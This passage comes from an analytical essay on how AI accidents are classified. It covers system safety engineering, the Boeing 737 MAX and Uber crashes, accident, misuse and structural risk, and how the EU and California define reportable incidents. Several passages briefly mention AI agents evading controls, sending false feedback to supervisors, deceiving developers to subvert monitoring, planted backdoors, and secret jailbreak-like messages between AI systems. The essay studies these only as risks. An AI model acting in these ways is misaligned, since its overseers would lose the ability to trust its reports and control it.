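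Chen and colleagues chose failures that existing tests could measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), published three months earlier, argues that alignment involves many ill-defined tasks that have no such tests and whose results are hard to check. Even if the AI agents doing the research were not sabotaging it, they could produce a convincing case for a new model's safety that contained a serious error. If neither humans nor other agents noticed the error, developers would wrongly believe they had aligned the model. Chen and colleagues agree that their findings may not extend to these ill-defined tasks.

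They also expect it to get harder for alignment to keep pace with capability. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each attempt took about half an hour. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably. Capability research would then improve faster than alignment research because its feedback is easier to get.

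## The system safety view that accidents belong to whole systems

Chen and colleagues reduced failures by changing a model, and most of the researchers discussed so far look for the cause of an accident in a model's objective, skill or aims. System safety is an engineering discipline that developed in the 20th century as technical systems became more complex. Its practitioners start from the harm and work back through everything that could have prevented it, including machines, operators, managers and regulators. Some of them think AI researchers examine too small a part of the problem.

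### Losses, hazards and requirements

System safety engineers use the word "accident" differently from Amodei and colleagues. Many of them follow the accident model of Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) explains that an accident in this model is any loss that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as a death, damaged property, pollution or a failed mission. The definition does not depend on what the designer intended.

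Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) quotes Leveson's definition of a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to an accident under the worst surrounding conditions. Engineers concentrate on hazards because they can often control the state of the system, but not conditions such as weather or traffic.

Suppose a robot mops an office corridor. The accident would be somebody slipping and breaking a wrist, and the hazard is a wet floor in a corridor that people can enter. "The robot shall mop the corridor every evening" is a system requirement because it describes what the owner wants the robot to do. Engineers turn the hazard into a constraint to get a safety requirement: "The robot shall not leave the floor wet while the corridor is open."

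Suppose the robot mops on schedule and the building's lights go off at eight to save energy. An employee who has stayed late walks into the dark corridor and slips on the wet floor. The robot and the lights both met their specifications, and nobody broke a rule, so a more reliable robot would not have prevented the fall. Leveson's central point is that an accident can happen without any component failing, because the danger lies in how the components interact.

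Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, mention a real example, a mid-air collision that raised the question of whether pilots must follow an automatic collision-avoidance system or may let a controller overrule it. The automatic system and the controller can both be doing their jobs and still give contradictory instructions. (AUC is a common measure of how well a model performs on a benchmark.)

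Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a program, a pilot or a regulator, sends commands, receives feedback, and acts on its current picture of the situation. Accidents happen when this control fails to keep the system within its safety constraints. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) outlines the method of analysis based on this view. Analysts list the unacceptable losses and the hazards that could lead to them, then draw a diagram of the controllers, commands and feedback. They ask when each command would be dangerous, including when it comes too late or not at all, and work out how each of these cases could arise.

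The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that major accidents are nearly unavoidable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) apply this argument to AI in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*. Perrow was less optimistic about prevention than Leveson, whose method assumes that engineers can find many of the dangerous interactions in advance and remove them from the design.

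### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The flight-control software involved followed fixed rules rather than learning from data, so engineers could specify its behaviour far more easily than a neural network's. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote a detailed official account, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), after an 18-month investigation.

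Boeing had fitted larger engines to an existing design, which made the aircraft less stable in some extreme conditions. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was supposed to compensate. When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air exceeded a set value, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. In a 2014 presentation, Boeing said that MCAS would operate near a stall, outside normal flight and with the autopilot off, and would make the plane handle much like an older model. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and gave it more power over the stabiliser.

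The aircraft had two sensors to measure this angle, but MCAS relied on only one of them at a time. The events before the first crash went as follows:

1. A mechanic fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air plane in Indonesia. The sensor had a calibration error.
2. On the next flight, MCAS responded to the false readings by pushing the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, realised what was happening and told the crew to cut the electrical power to the stabiliser.
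3. After landing, the captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log, but not the use of the cutout switches.
4. The following day, another crew took off in the same plane as flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought it. The plane crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

Less than five months later, false readings triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. It crashed after six minutes, killing 157 people.

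On each flight, MCAS responded to a reading above the limit roughly as programmed. Many of the decisions that made this fatal were outside the software. In 2015 Boeing engineers questioned the reliance on one sensor, and in 2016 the effect of repeated activation, but colleagues dismissed the concerns or did not investigate them thoroughly. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated the finding in six internal documents, but the committee found no sign that the company ever told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator.

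Boeing assumed that crews would react faster. It followed FAA guidance that pilots respond within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would cope with the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. Most pilots did not know that MCAS existed. Within hours of approving the more powerful version, Boeing had asked the FAA for permission to remove it from the pilots' manual, and the FAA had agreed. An alert meant to warn when the two sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80% of the aircraft. Boeing knew this by August 2017 but postponed the repair until 2020.

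Boeing had also argued to regulators that a similar system worked well on a military tanker. Kroll and colleagues reply that the 737 MAX version differed in important ways, which Boeing did not explain to pilots. Good results in one aircraft were weak evidence of what would happen in another, with different crews and information.

A calculation with partly invented numbers shows how much depended on the pilots. Suppose a sensor gives a dangerous false reading on one flight in 100,000, and the crew fails to recover one time in 1,000. Multiplying these gives one crash in 100 million flights. But of the three flights on which the NTSB studied such an activation, two crashed. If crews fail two times out of three, the estimate becomes one crash in 150,000 flights with the same sensor. Three flights are far too few for a reliable rate, but enough to cast doubt on the assumed one in 1,000.

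The 737 MAX is better evidence that design and management can turn a small fault into a disaster than that disasters can happen without any fault. People sometimes cite it as an accident in which every part met its specification, which is only partly right. A sensor was faulty, and MCAS broke two of Boeing's own design requirements, which said that it must not interfere objectionably with piloting or hinder recovery from a dive. Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations, and the committee concluded that the regulations themselves were flawed.

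Indonesian investigators took a similarly broad view of the first crash. They named nine contributing factors, which AIN (2019) reported covered design flaws, weak oversight, the crew's teamwork and poor maintenance. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) quotes the investigators' definition of a contributing factor, which is anything whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. An accident can have many such factors, so finding one in a company's management does not rule out the software as another.

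### Meeting the designer's intent

A system can also do exactly what its designer wants and harm somebody else. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that AI researchers have confused safety with meeting requirements. A system requirement turns somebody's intentions or needs into a function the system must perform. Value alignment means designing AI systems so that their goals and behaviour fit human values, and Khlaaf regards it as one kind of requirement. Safety means that the system does not harm people, the environment or property, and the intention behind a requirement may itself lead to such harm.

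She illustrates this with a self-driving car. Its system requirement is to get into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is not to cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or swerve at more than 2 metres per second squared. The system requirement serves the passenger, while the safety requirement protects people who may have no stake in the journey.

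Khlaaf says that developers who equate safety with meeting their own intentions can avoid responsibility for everything else. Developers with good intentions still need a hazard analysis, because a complex system can meet a well-meant specification and still cause harm. This is a strong objection to Christiano and Brockman's 2016 explanation that preventing accidents means getting systems to do what people want. If a company wants an app to keep children on their phones all night, and it does, the app harms the children even though it did what the company wanted.

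The objection is weaker against later alignment research, because Christiano presented intent alignment as one problem among several, and Shah and colleagues listed misuse and structural risks separately. Khlaaf also calls measures of alignment "subjective at best", but system safety requires value judgements too, because somebody must decide which losses are unacceptable. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) notes that engineers have traditionally applied system safety where people agree on what is unsafe, such as an aeroplane that could crash. People agree much less about when a chatbot's answer to a political question does harm.

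### Real cases and the 2016 list

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares three of the five problems from 2016 with real deployments. The paper dates from a 2020 workshop, so its cases are older than today's language models.

For safe exploration they chose two fatal car crashes. In 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman crossing the road outside a crosswalk. The software had not identified her, and the test driver was distracted by a phone. The crash looks like the absent supervisor problem, which researchers had studied in grid puzzles, though Uber did have a system of supervision. Managers could check afterwards what their drivers had been doing, but the NTSB found that they rarely did so, and gave the company's "inadequate safety culture" as the cause.

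In the other crash, in Florida in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could take control at any moment, which AI researchers call safe interruptibility, but he had come to rely on the automation and did not react. The NTSB criticised Tesla's method of checking that drivers were paying attention. Kroll and colleagues add that people are generally poor backups for automation, because they become complacent and lose track of the situation when they are not actively in control.

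Raji and Dobbe illustrate side effects with a lawsuit against Netflix, which had exposed subscribers' private records in a contest to improve its recommendations. They point out that a company may knowingly make a choice that benefits it and harms other people. They also count harms that come from producing an AI system rather than from how the finished system behaves, such as poor pay for the people who label data.

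They illustrate scalable oversight with an IBM Watson system for recommending cancer treatments, on which a Texas hospital spent $62 million over five years. Privacy laws kept the developers from using patient records, so the system learned from official guidelines and published studies. Regulators then approved a highly effective new drug on the basis of only 55 patients, four of them with lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines in response, but those few cases were not enough to change Watson's recommendations.

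Raji and Dobbe conclude that the 2016 list neglects mistakes in ordinary engineering work, such as integration and maintenance. They want researchers to derive safety problems from real cases and to consider how a system affects everyone, not just whether it does what its designer intended.

Their cases support these conclusions to different degrees. The car crashes are the best evidence, because investigators examined the whole operation and emphasized supervision, while a researcher using the 2016 list might have studied only the software. Still, a better detector would probably have saved the woman in Tempe as well. The cars probably weren't exploring in the 2016 sense, since they were collecting data while their existing software drove. The Watson case was not an accident in the 2016 sense, because no doctor trusted the system enough to use it on patients.

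### Who should prevent accidents?

If accidents depend so much on how organisations use a system, the people who train models cannot prevent them all. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) place the main responsibility on the companies that develop or deploy AI systems. They expect market forces to give these companies enough incentive to prevent accidents in many cases, and want regulation to fill the gaps. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. For accidents in otherwise harmless applications, they compare AI to nuclear power, not nuclear weapons. The harm from a nuclear power accident falls on people living nearby, and in many countries this led to a powerful backlash against the industry.

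This view resembles Huang's argument that companies must make safe products to sell them, but it gives more weight to regulators and the organisations that use AI. The 737 MAX is evidence both for and against it. Boeing had strong commercial reasons to avoid a crash and worked under a specialised regulator, but these did not prevent either crash. Authorities then grounded the whole fleet for well over a year. The incentives eventually worked, but only after 346 people had died. A society can learn from accidents in this way as long as each one is limited and people can stop using the technology afterwards.

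Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people can keep control of advanced AI without aligning it first. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a follow-up to their essay, acknowledges that many people find the essay's framework useful for economics but do not accept its views on safety.

### A component that nobody can fully specify

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, one of the replies, comes from AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and disputes the claim that control without alignment is enough. This disagreement reflects a more general doubt about applying safety engineering to AI. Engineers normally analyse parts whose behaviour they can specify and test, and a general-purpose learned model may not be such a part.

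MCAS could only move the stabiliser, and Boeing misjudged when it would do so and how pilots would respond. An AI agent with access to a computer can write almost any program and send almost any message, so analysts cannot list all its commands and work out when each would be dangerous.

Khlaaf concedes much of this. She writes that a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns, so engineers cannot work out its behaviour from its design. They also cannot rely on formal verification and comprehensive testing as they do for ordinary software, and they cannot yet estimate how often a model will fail. In one example, she rates the severity of biased output from a language model as "critical" and puts its likelihood between one in 1,000 and one in 10, but she leaves methods for finding such likelihoods to future research.

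Khlaaf's solution is for companies to define the conditions in which each application of a general-purpose model should work properly, and to look for hazards within them. For a self-driving car, engineers call these conditions the operational design domain, which might be a motorway in clear weather. Regulators similarly certify a particular design of aircraft for particular conditions, rather than vehicles in general. Defining these conditions seems practical for a hospital that uses a model only to summarise records, but it is much harder for an assistant that people buy because it will attempt almost anything they ask.

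Engineers can also add a simpler mechanism that overrides dangerous commands from the part they do not understand. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* applies Leveson's method to a neural network with such a mechanism, called run-time assurance, which is much like the shields that Shah and colleagues recommend. The analysts then need to know less about what the network has learned, but the mechanism has to recognise danger. This is feasible when danger means exceeding a speed or coming too close to an obstacle, whereas no instrument can measure in the same way whether a long computer program or a persuasive message will do harm.

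Kroll and colleagues deny that AI is so unusual. They say that surprising behaviour is common in complex systems. Their example is a space shuttle flight on which a crack turned one electronic component into another, so that the control modules interpreted the sensors differently. They regard alignment as a property of a component, necessary for responsible design but not enough to establish safety.

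The doubt about learned models most damages methods that infer a system's safety from the reliability of its parts, which Leveson and her followers also reject. Analysts using her own method can treat a model as an unpredictable source of commands and work out what will contain them. The method has a more serious problem if the model works against its operators. Unlike a cracked component, a capable agent might search for a way around the controls. It might also send its supervisors false feedback, leaving them as badly informed as the pilots of the 737 MAX.

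Engineers have extended Leveson's method to cybersecurity, where they expect an adversary. To apply it to a model that might resist control, they would need to know what the model can do and whether it is likely to resist, which alignment researchers study. Kroll and colleagues do not help with this, because they reject questions about disasters caused by AI itself or by hypothetical future systems. Their case is therefore much stronger for accidents with the AI systems that organisations use now than for a model that deliberately evades control.

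Alignment researchers' answer to the 737 MAX crashes is equally incomplete. A perfectly aligned controller could have made the same error if its designers had made one faulty sensor its only source of information. In DeepMind's terms this would be a mistake, and Shah and colleagues leave most mistakes to standard safety practices such as testing. Boeing had such practices, and its engineers asked the right questions years before the crashes, but the company put the aircraft into service without resolving them.

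## Whether accident, misuse and structural risk are the right categories

Nobody wanted the two Boeing crashes, so they were accidents by the 2016 definition, but the word may seem too mild for a danger that people at the company knew about. "Misuse" does not fit either, because nobody set out to do harm. Several researchers think that many AI risks fit neither category well, and that dividing risks into accidents and misuse leads people to look for remedies in the wrong places.

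### The last step in a causal chain

By 2019, AI risks were already usually divided into accidents and misuse. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an article on the national security site Lawfare, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) describe misuse as people using AI unethically. The clearest cases are those where the users intend harm, such as automated fraud with faked voices. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use "accident" much as Amodei and colleagues did.

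The division is useful because each category calls for a different remedy. Governments and companies can reduce misuse by keeping dangerous capabilities away from people who would abuse them, for example by reviewing research before publication. Engineers can reduce accidents by making systems easier to understand and less likely to fail badly in new circumstances. A speech recognition service, for example, needs better accuracy to help callers with unfamiliar accents and identity checks on customers to guard against fraudsters, because neither remedy solves the other problem.

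Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that the accident and misuse categories direct attention to the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Their example is the railways before the First World War. On one interpretation, interlocking timetables forced European states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war even though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, but the example shows how a technology can do damage by changing the choices people face.

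AI might weaken nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to retaliate after an attack. If AI made it much easier to find hidden submarines and missiles, a state might fear losing its weapons and strike first in a crisis. The resulting war need not involve any AI weapons.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe call this way of looking at risk structural, and contrast it with the other two. People who think about misuse imagine changing a malicious person's motives or access, and people who think about accidents imagine a more careful or competent engineer. People who take the structural view assume that changing one person's behaviour would often leave the risk about the same.

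Suppose ten companies each have a 10% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If one company eliminated its risk, that chance would fall only to 61%, and perhaps not even that far if customers moved to less careful competitors. A rule that halved every company's risk would reduce the chance to 40%. Any company that caused a disaster could still deserve blame for it, even though its caution alone would have made little difference to the total risk.

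### The Uber crash

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example from AI is the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, in which a self-driving car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. By their account, written nine months before the NTSB adopted its final report, commentators at first blamed the car's vision, but the car had detected the woman early enough for emergency braking to save her. Engineers had turned the emergency brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make their car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

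The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) only partly supports this account. The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was travelling at 44 miles per hour, so she was about 110 metres away, and it could have stopped in roughly 40 metres within Uber's braking limits. But the software did not recognise her as a pedestrian or as a danger. Its designers had not allowed for people who cross away from a crosswalk, so it classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle at different moments. Each time the software changed the classification, it discarded its record of her movements and could no longer predict where she was going.

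The software identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held off braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to, while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over. Uber told investigators that it had added this delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. After the delay, the car could no longer avoid a collision within Uber's limits, and the software did not brake hard just to soften an impact. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car was still going 39 miles per hour when the operator grabbed the wheel, 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman.

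The car also had Volvo's own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Uber later made Volvo's system available during automated driving, so the companies could evidently overcome the incompatibility.

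Zwetsloot and Dafoe were therefore right that the car had detected the woman in time and that people had chosen to restrict its braking. Uber and Volvo explained the restriction to investigators by citing false alarms and incompatible equipment, not careers or competitors, although a company in less of a hurry might have solved these problems before testing on public roads. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe were too quick to dismiss the car's perception as a cause. If the software had recognised a pedestrian at 110 metres and predicted her path, the car would not have needed emergency braking.

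The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She looked down towards her phone 23 times in about the last three minutes, and the investigators thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to react. They also listed the company's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators, the pedestrian's choice of where to cross, and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transportation department. This causal chain is already much longer than the one Zwetsloot and Dafoe criticised.

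By their own test, however, the crash is better described as an accident with structural causes than as a pure case of structural risk, because either an attentive operator or a working brake system would probably have saved the woman. The NTSB also recommended remedies for the structural causes. It asked the federal regulator to require a safety self-assessment from every company that tests such cars, and Arizona to require a plan for dealing with inattentive operators. Such rules make it harder for a careless company to gain an advantage over a careful one.

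### Is "accident" too mild a word?

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) criticizes these terms more directly. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Krueger expects companies to deploy AI recklessly unless regulation stops them, because most people are somewhat selfish and will accept a little extra risk to the world for a large personal benefit. Krueger argues that calling a resulting disaster an accident makes it sound unpredictable, when it was an obvious risk that people did not take seriously enough. Calling it misuse
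suggests that someone wanted to destroy the world, which almost nobody does.

Lawyers have words for the cases in between. A commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an essay Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, lists five grades of responsibility. The emergency line with a speech recogniser can illustrate each one.

| Grade | State of mind | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Wants the harm | Builds the recogniser to reject callers with a certain accent |
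| Oblique intent | Knows the harm will follow as a side effect | Knows these callers will not get help, but installs it to save money |
| Recklessness | Knows the harm may follow | Suspects a problem with accents and installs it without checking |
| Negligence | Should have known | Never thinks of testing accents, as a competent company would |
| Accident | Could not have been expected to know | Tests widely, but a new telephone network distorts speech in a way nobody foresaw |

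Under the 2016 definition by Amodei and colleagues, every row except the first could describe an accident, because the company is not trying to cause the harm. On the legal scale, only the last row describes an accident. Krueger mainly objects that people hear "accident" in this narrower sense even when the writer means the wider one.

Other researchers who replied to Krueger understood "accident" differently. John Wentworth associated it with an obvious risk that nobody had mitigated, which he thought was typical of industrial accidents. Rohin Shah said that when a company deploys a product, the word suggests that someone is to blame, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. He thought "structural" was more likely to excuse people, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation is at fault. Steven Byrnes pointed out that a presidential commission on the "accident" at the Three Mile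 Island nuclear plant had assigned plenty of blame.

Rob Bensinger worried that "accident" sounds minor, like breaking a plate. But he did not favour replacing it with "recklessness", because researchers who never feel reckless would conclude that the warning applied to somebody else. He also thought the word would shift attention from the properties of the AI system to the psychology of its developers.

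The evidence on usage mostly favours these replies. The NTSB severely criticised Uber in its findings on Tempe, which it published as a "Highway Accident Report". The agency also states that assigning fault is not its job, so its use of "accident" neither blames nor excuses anyone. Krueger's worry does have some basis. Another participant noted that people in road safety have begun to avoid "accident" because it seems to imply that nobody was to blame. A writer can deal with this by saying that an accident was foreseeable or that a company was negligent.

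### More careful developers or different incentives?

Choosing another word would not settle whether more careful developers could prevent most of the harm. Krueger preferred "structural" because talk of accidents suggests that developers just need to take more care, even though their incentives push them to take less. He conceded to Shah that "structural" might let people off too lightly, and later added that his main objection was to treating accident and misuse as the only two possibilities.

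Byrnes agreed with him on that point. He imagined two countries at war, each with a highly capable AI system that its generals have ordered to win. Both systems obey, and together they kill everyone. Byrnes would not call this an accident, because neither system departed from its designers' wishes, but he would not necessarily call it misuse either. Krueger replied that the designers had hardly intended everyone's death, and that intentions are perhaps best thought of as incomplete specifications. The designer who forgot about the vase also left a specification incomplete.

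Byrnes still wanted a simple way to say that an AI system might kill people against the wishes of those who switched it on. In his experience, newcomers tend to assume, even after repeated explanations, that the danger must come from somebody who wants it to happen. Bensinger proposed dividing risks only by whether the developers intended the bad outcome. Under this rule, even a would-be dictator who failed to control his AI system would cause an accident, because his plans would make no difference to the result.

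Bensinger's rule classifies almost every case, including the war. But it puts the war in the same category as the broken vase, although better engineering could protect the vase and would do little to stop the generals. The more cases "accident" covers, the less useful it is for choosing a remedy, which was the main purpose of the division.

Adding structural risk as a third category creates a different difficulty. Krueger claimed that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, and recommended "Clarifications about structural risk from AI" as an introduction. That essay treats structure mainly as a perspective from which people can examine any risk, including accidents and misuse, and says that on this view it makes no sense to ask what proportion of risk is structural. People can define a category of risks in which incentives are especially important, but its boundaries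 will be vague. The essay's own treatment of the Uber crash illustrates this, since it lists the crash among risks with structural causes and adds that one could also describe it as an accident. (It also wrongly calls the victim a passenger.)

A structural perspective therefore seems more useful for finding causes than for classifying cases. Investigators can ask what the system did, what its users wanted, and what pressures the developer was under, without having to attribute the harm to only one of these.

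### Misuse by way of an AI agent

Shah and colleagues at DeepMind separated misuse from misalignment because they expected to treat them differently. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on his research at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) suggested dropping the distinction. He said that people currently use AI systems as tools, but as systems become agents, misusing one will largely mean telling it to do something harmful by itself. After that, it may behave just like an agent that chose the harmful goal without being asked.

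Ngo thought much of the technical work would be the same too. A company needs much of the same equipment to monitor its users' requests as to monitor the AI system. Detecting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone has planted in a model to make it behave badly, resembles detecting a model that behaves well until it finds an opportunity to behave badly. One AI system might also send another a secret message that causes bad behaviour, much as a person does with a jailbreak.

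Ngo argued that for governments, it often matters more who is involved. The worst biological weapons probably come from states, which will have AI whatever the rules on publication are, so open models might be valuable for defence. Many people treat these weapons as a problem of terrorists with freely available models, a view that seems to justify restricting those models. Ngo proposed thinking instead about "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AI systems that try to seize power illegitimately. Outsiders could oppose such a group without knowing whether its human or its AI members were in charge.

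This works best for defences that respond to behaviour, such as monitoring, and for struggles over power. It is of little use in explaining the Uber crash, in which nobody was seeking power, so it could replace the distinction between misuse and misalignment but not the whole idea of an accident. Anyone trying to prevent a repeat also needs to know where a harmful goal came from. If a customer gave the order, the company can close the account, but if the model acquired the goal in training, every other copy may have it too.

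### When obedience makes misuse easier

Some measures may even reduce one danger and increase the other. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) examines this possibility for a future AI system that surpasses people in virtually all cognitive abilities. If its goals conflict with those of its designers, it might take control from humanity. If it reliably does what its operators want, they might use it to dominate everyone else, which would be harder with a system that ignored their instructions.

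The philosopher Simon Friederich had earlier treated this as a matter of definition, because a completely aligned system tries to do whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the answer depends on whose goals the system follows. If it gave proper weight to everyone whose interests matter morally, no group would be left for the operators to exploit. Alignment also comes in degrees, and it can be static, matching people's goals at one time, or dynamic, keeping up as those goals change. Dynamic alignment protects better against a system whose aims have become outdated, but it is also more useful to someone with a long-term harmful plan.

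They conclude that whether the trade-off exists is an empirical question, and that it probably does for several current methods. Training on human feedback makes models more helpful and more honest, and both qualities are useful to criminals. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, and anyone who can train a model further can cheaply undo much of that training. The researchers who introduced constitutional AI, a method in which a language model supplies the feedback, acknowledged that the method would make it "easier to train pernicious systems". Safety researchers also often aim to build systems that people can correct at any time, but someone else could use the same feature to redirect them.

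The effect depends on refusals, as an invented example shows. Suppose an assistant receives a million requests, 100 of them from criminals, and succeeds at half of them regardless of who asks. It completes 50 criminal requests. If developers raise its success rate to 99%, ordinary users suffer about 10,000 failures instead of 500,000, but the assistant completes 99 criminal requests. Getting it to refuse about half of the criminal requests would bring that number back to about 50. Without refusals, whether the improvement is worthwhile depends on how much harm each crime does compared with an ordinary failure.

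Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion necessarily speculative. It rests on a few techniques in a young field and extrapolates from chatbots to systems that do not yet exist. It is stronger for misuse that requires long, reliable work than for misuse where an unreliable answer is enough to do damage. A highly capable agent that firmly aimed to resist misuse might also be safer than a tool, although few people want an assistant that resists them.

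Some measures avoid the trade-off. Making a model's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs defends against jailbreaks without obviously making the model more useful to criminals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung put more weight on governance, including independent risk assessments, clear liability, and less intense races between companies or states. They expect such measures to reduce both dangers in most cases. One exception is publishing a model's weights, which helps independent safety researchers and prevents a few organisations from monopolising the technology, but also lets anyone retrain the model for harmful purposes.

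### Should AI safety cover every harm?

If preventing one harm can increase another, someone has to compare the two, which is difficult when separate groups of researchers study them. This difficulty is one practical reason in favor of Harding and Kirk-Giannini's view that all research aimed at reducing harm from AI belongs to AI safety.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare this definition with two narrower ones. Some researchers reserve "AI safety" for catastrophes caused by future systems, and others treat it as a branch of safety engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge each definition by how well it explains what existing research has in common and by how much harm it would help to prevent. A focus on catastrophes fits poorly with a field that mostly experiments on present models. It also separates problems with a shared cause, since a language model can produce both hate speech and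 bomb-making instructions because both were in its training text. A definition based on engineering methods would leave out philosophical work on whether intelligent agents have reasons to seek power.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini anticipate the worry that catastrophic risks would lose priority in a broader field. They reply that these risks would no longer get priority automatically, but would still get it if work on them prevented more harm than the alternatives. They suspect that such work does not prevent more harm. They want AI companies to stop separating "ethics" teams from "safety" teams, and research on bias and on catastrophe to appear at the same conferences.

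Their argument is persuasive about who should talk to whom, but less so about funding, because ranking projects by merit requires comparing common harms, which people can count, with disasters that have never happened. A funder who distrusts such comparisons might reasonably keep separate budgets for the two. The broad definition also does not replace the division into accident, misuse and structural risk, because researchers who agree that a harm belongs to their field still have to find out what caused it before they can choose a remedy.

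### What counts as an incident in law

Legislators who require companies to report incidents also have to decide which harms count. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
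- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition of a serious incident depends on the damage caused. It does not mention the intent of the developer, the user or the system. It does not require a malfunction either, so on its wording a system that works perfectly for a criminal could cause a serious incident. What the system knew is also irrelevant, although that decided whether DeepMind's grid controller had made a mistake or was misaligned. A power cut that engineers repaired the same day might not qualify unless it also caused one of the other listed harms.

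The California Legislature took a different approach in *California SB 53* (2025), which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as the first US state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models. A critical safety incident is one of four things:

1. Somebody gains access to a model's weights without permission, or alters or removes them, and this results in death or injury.
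2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments limited some of these categories to cases of actual harm. The last category still does not require actual harm. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These incidents include a model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, which is typically misuse, and a model escaping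 the control of its developer or user, which is closer to misalignment.

The EU definition is closer to Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad idea of safety, because it covers unlawful discrimination as well as deaths. The Californian definition is much closer to the focus on catastrophe that they criticise. Its reference to foreseeable risk is also relevant to Krueger's complaint, because the law covers a disaster that a developer could have predicted, but one that nobody could have predicted may fall outside the second category.

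SB 53 has no general test of intent, and a company has to report an incident whether or not anyone meant it to happen. But two parts of the law come close to requiring a judgment about the AI system's own aims. One kind of catastrophic risk is that a model acting without meaningful human oversight does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. Those crimes normally depend on the offender's state of mind, and the law does not specify how to apply that requirement to a model. The deception category raises a similar question, because a model that gives its developer a false report may be subverting the developer's monitoring or may simply be wrong. The company generally has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it.

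## Whether more capable systems have fewer accidents

Once companies have to report serious incidents, regulators will be able to count them. The count might rise because AI systems have become more dangerous or because people are using them more. Whether more capable systems have fewer accidents also depends on the measure, which could be how often a system fails at a task, how many of its failures come from pursuing a wrong aim, or how much total harm its failures do.

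### More accidents at a lower failure rate

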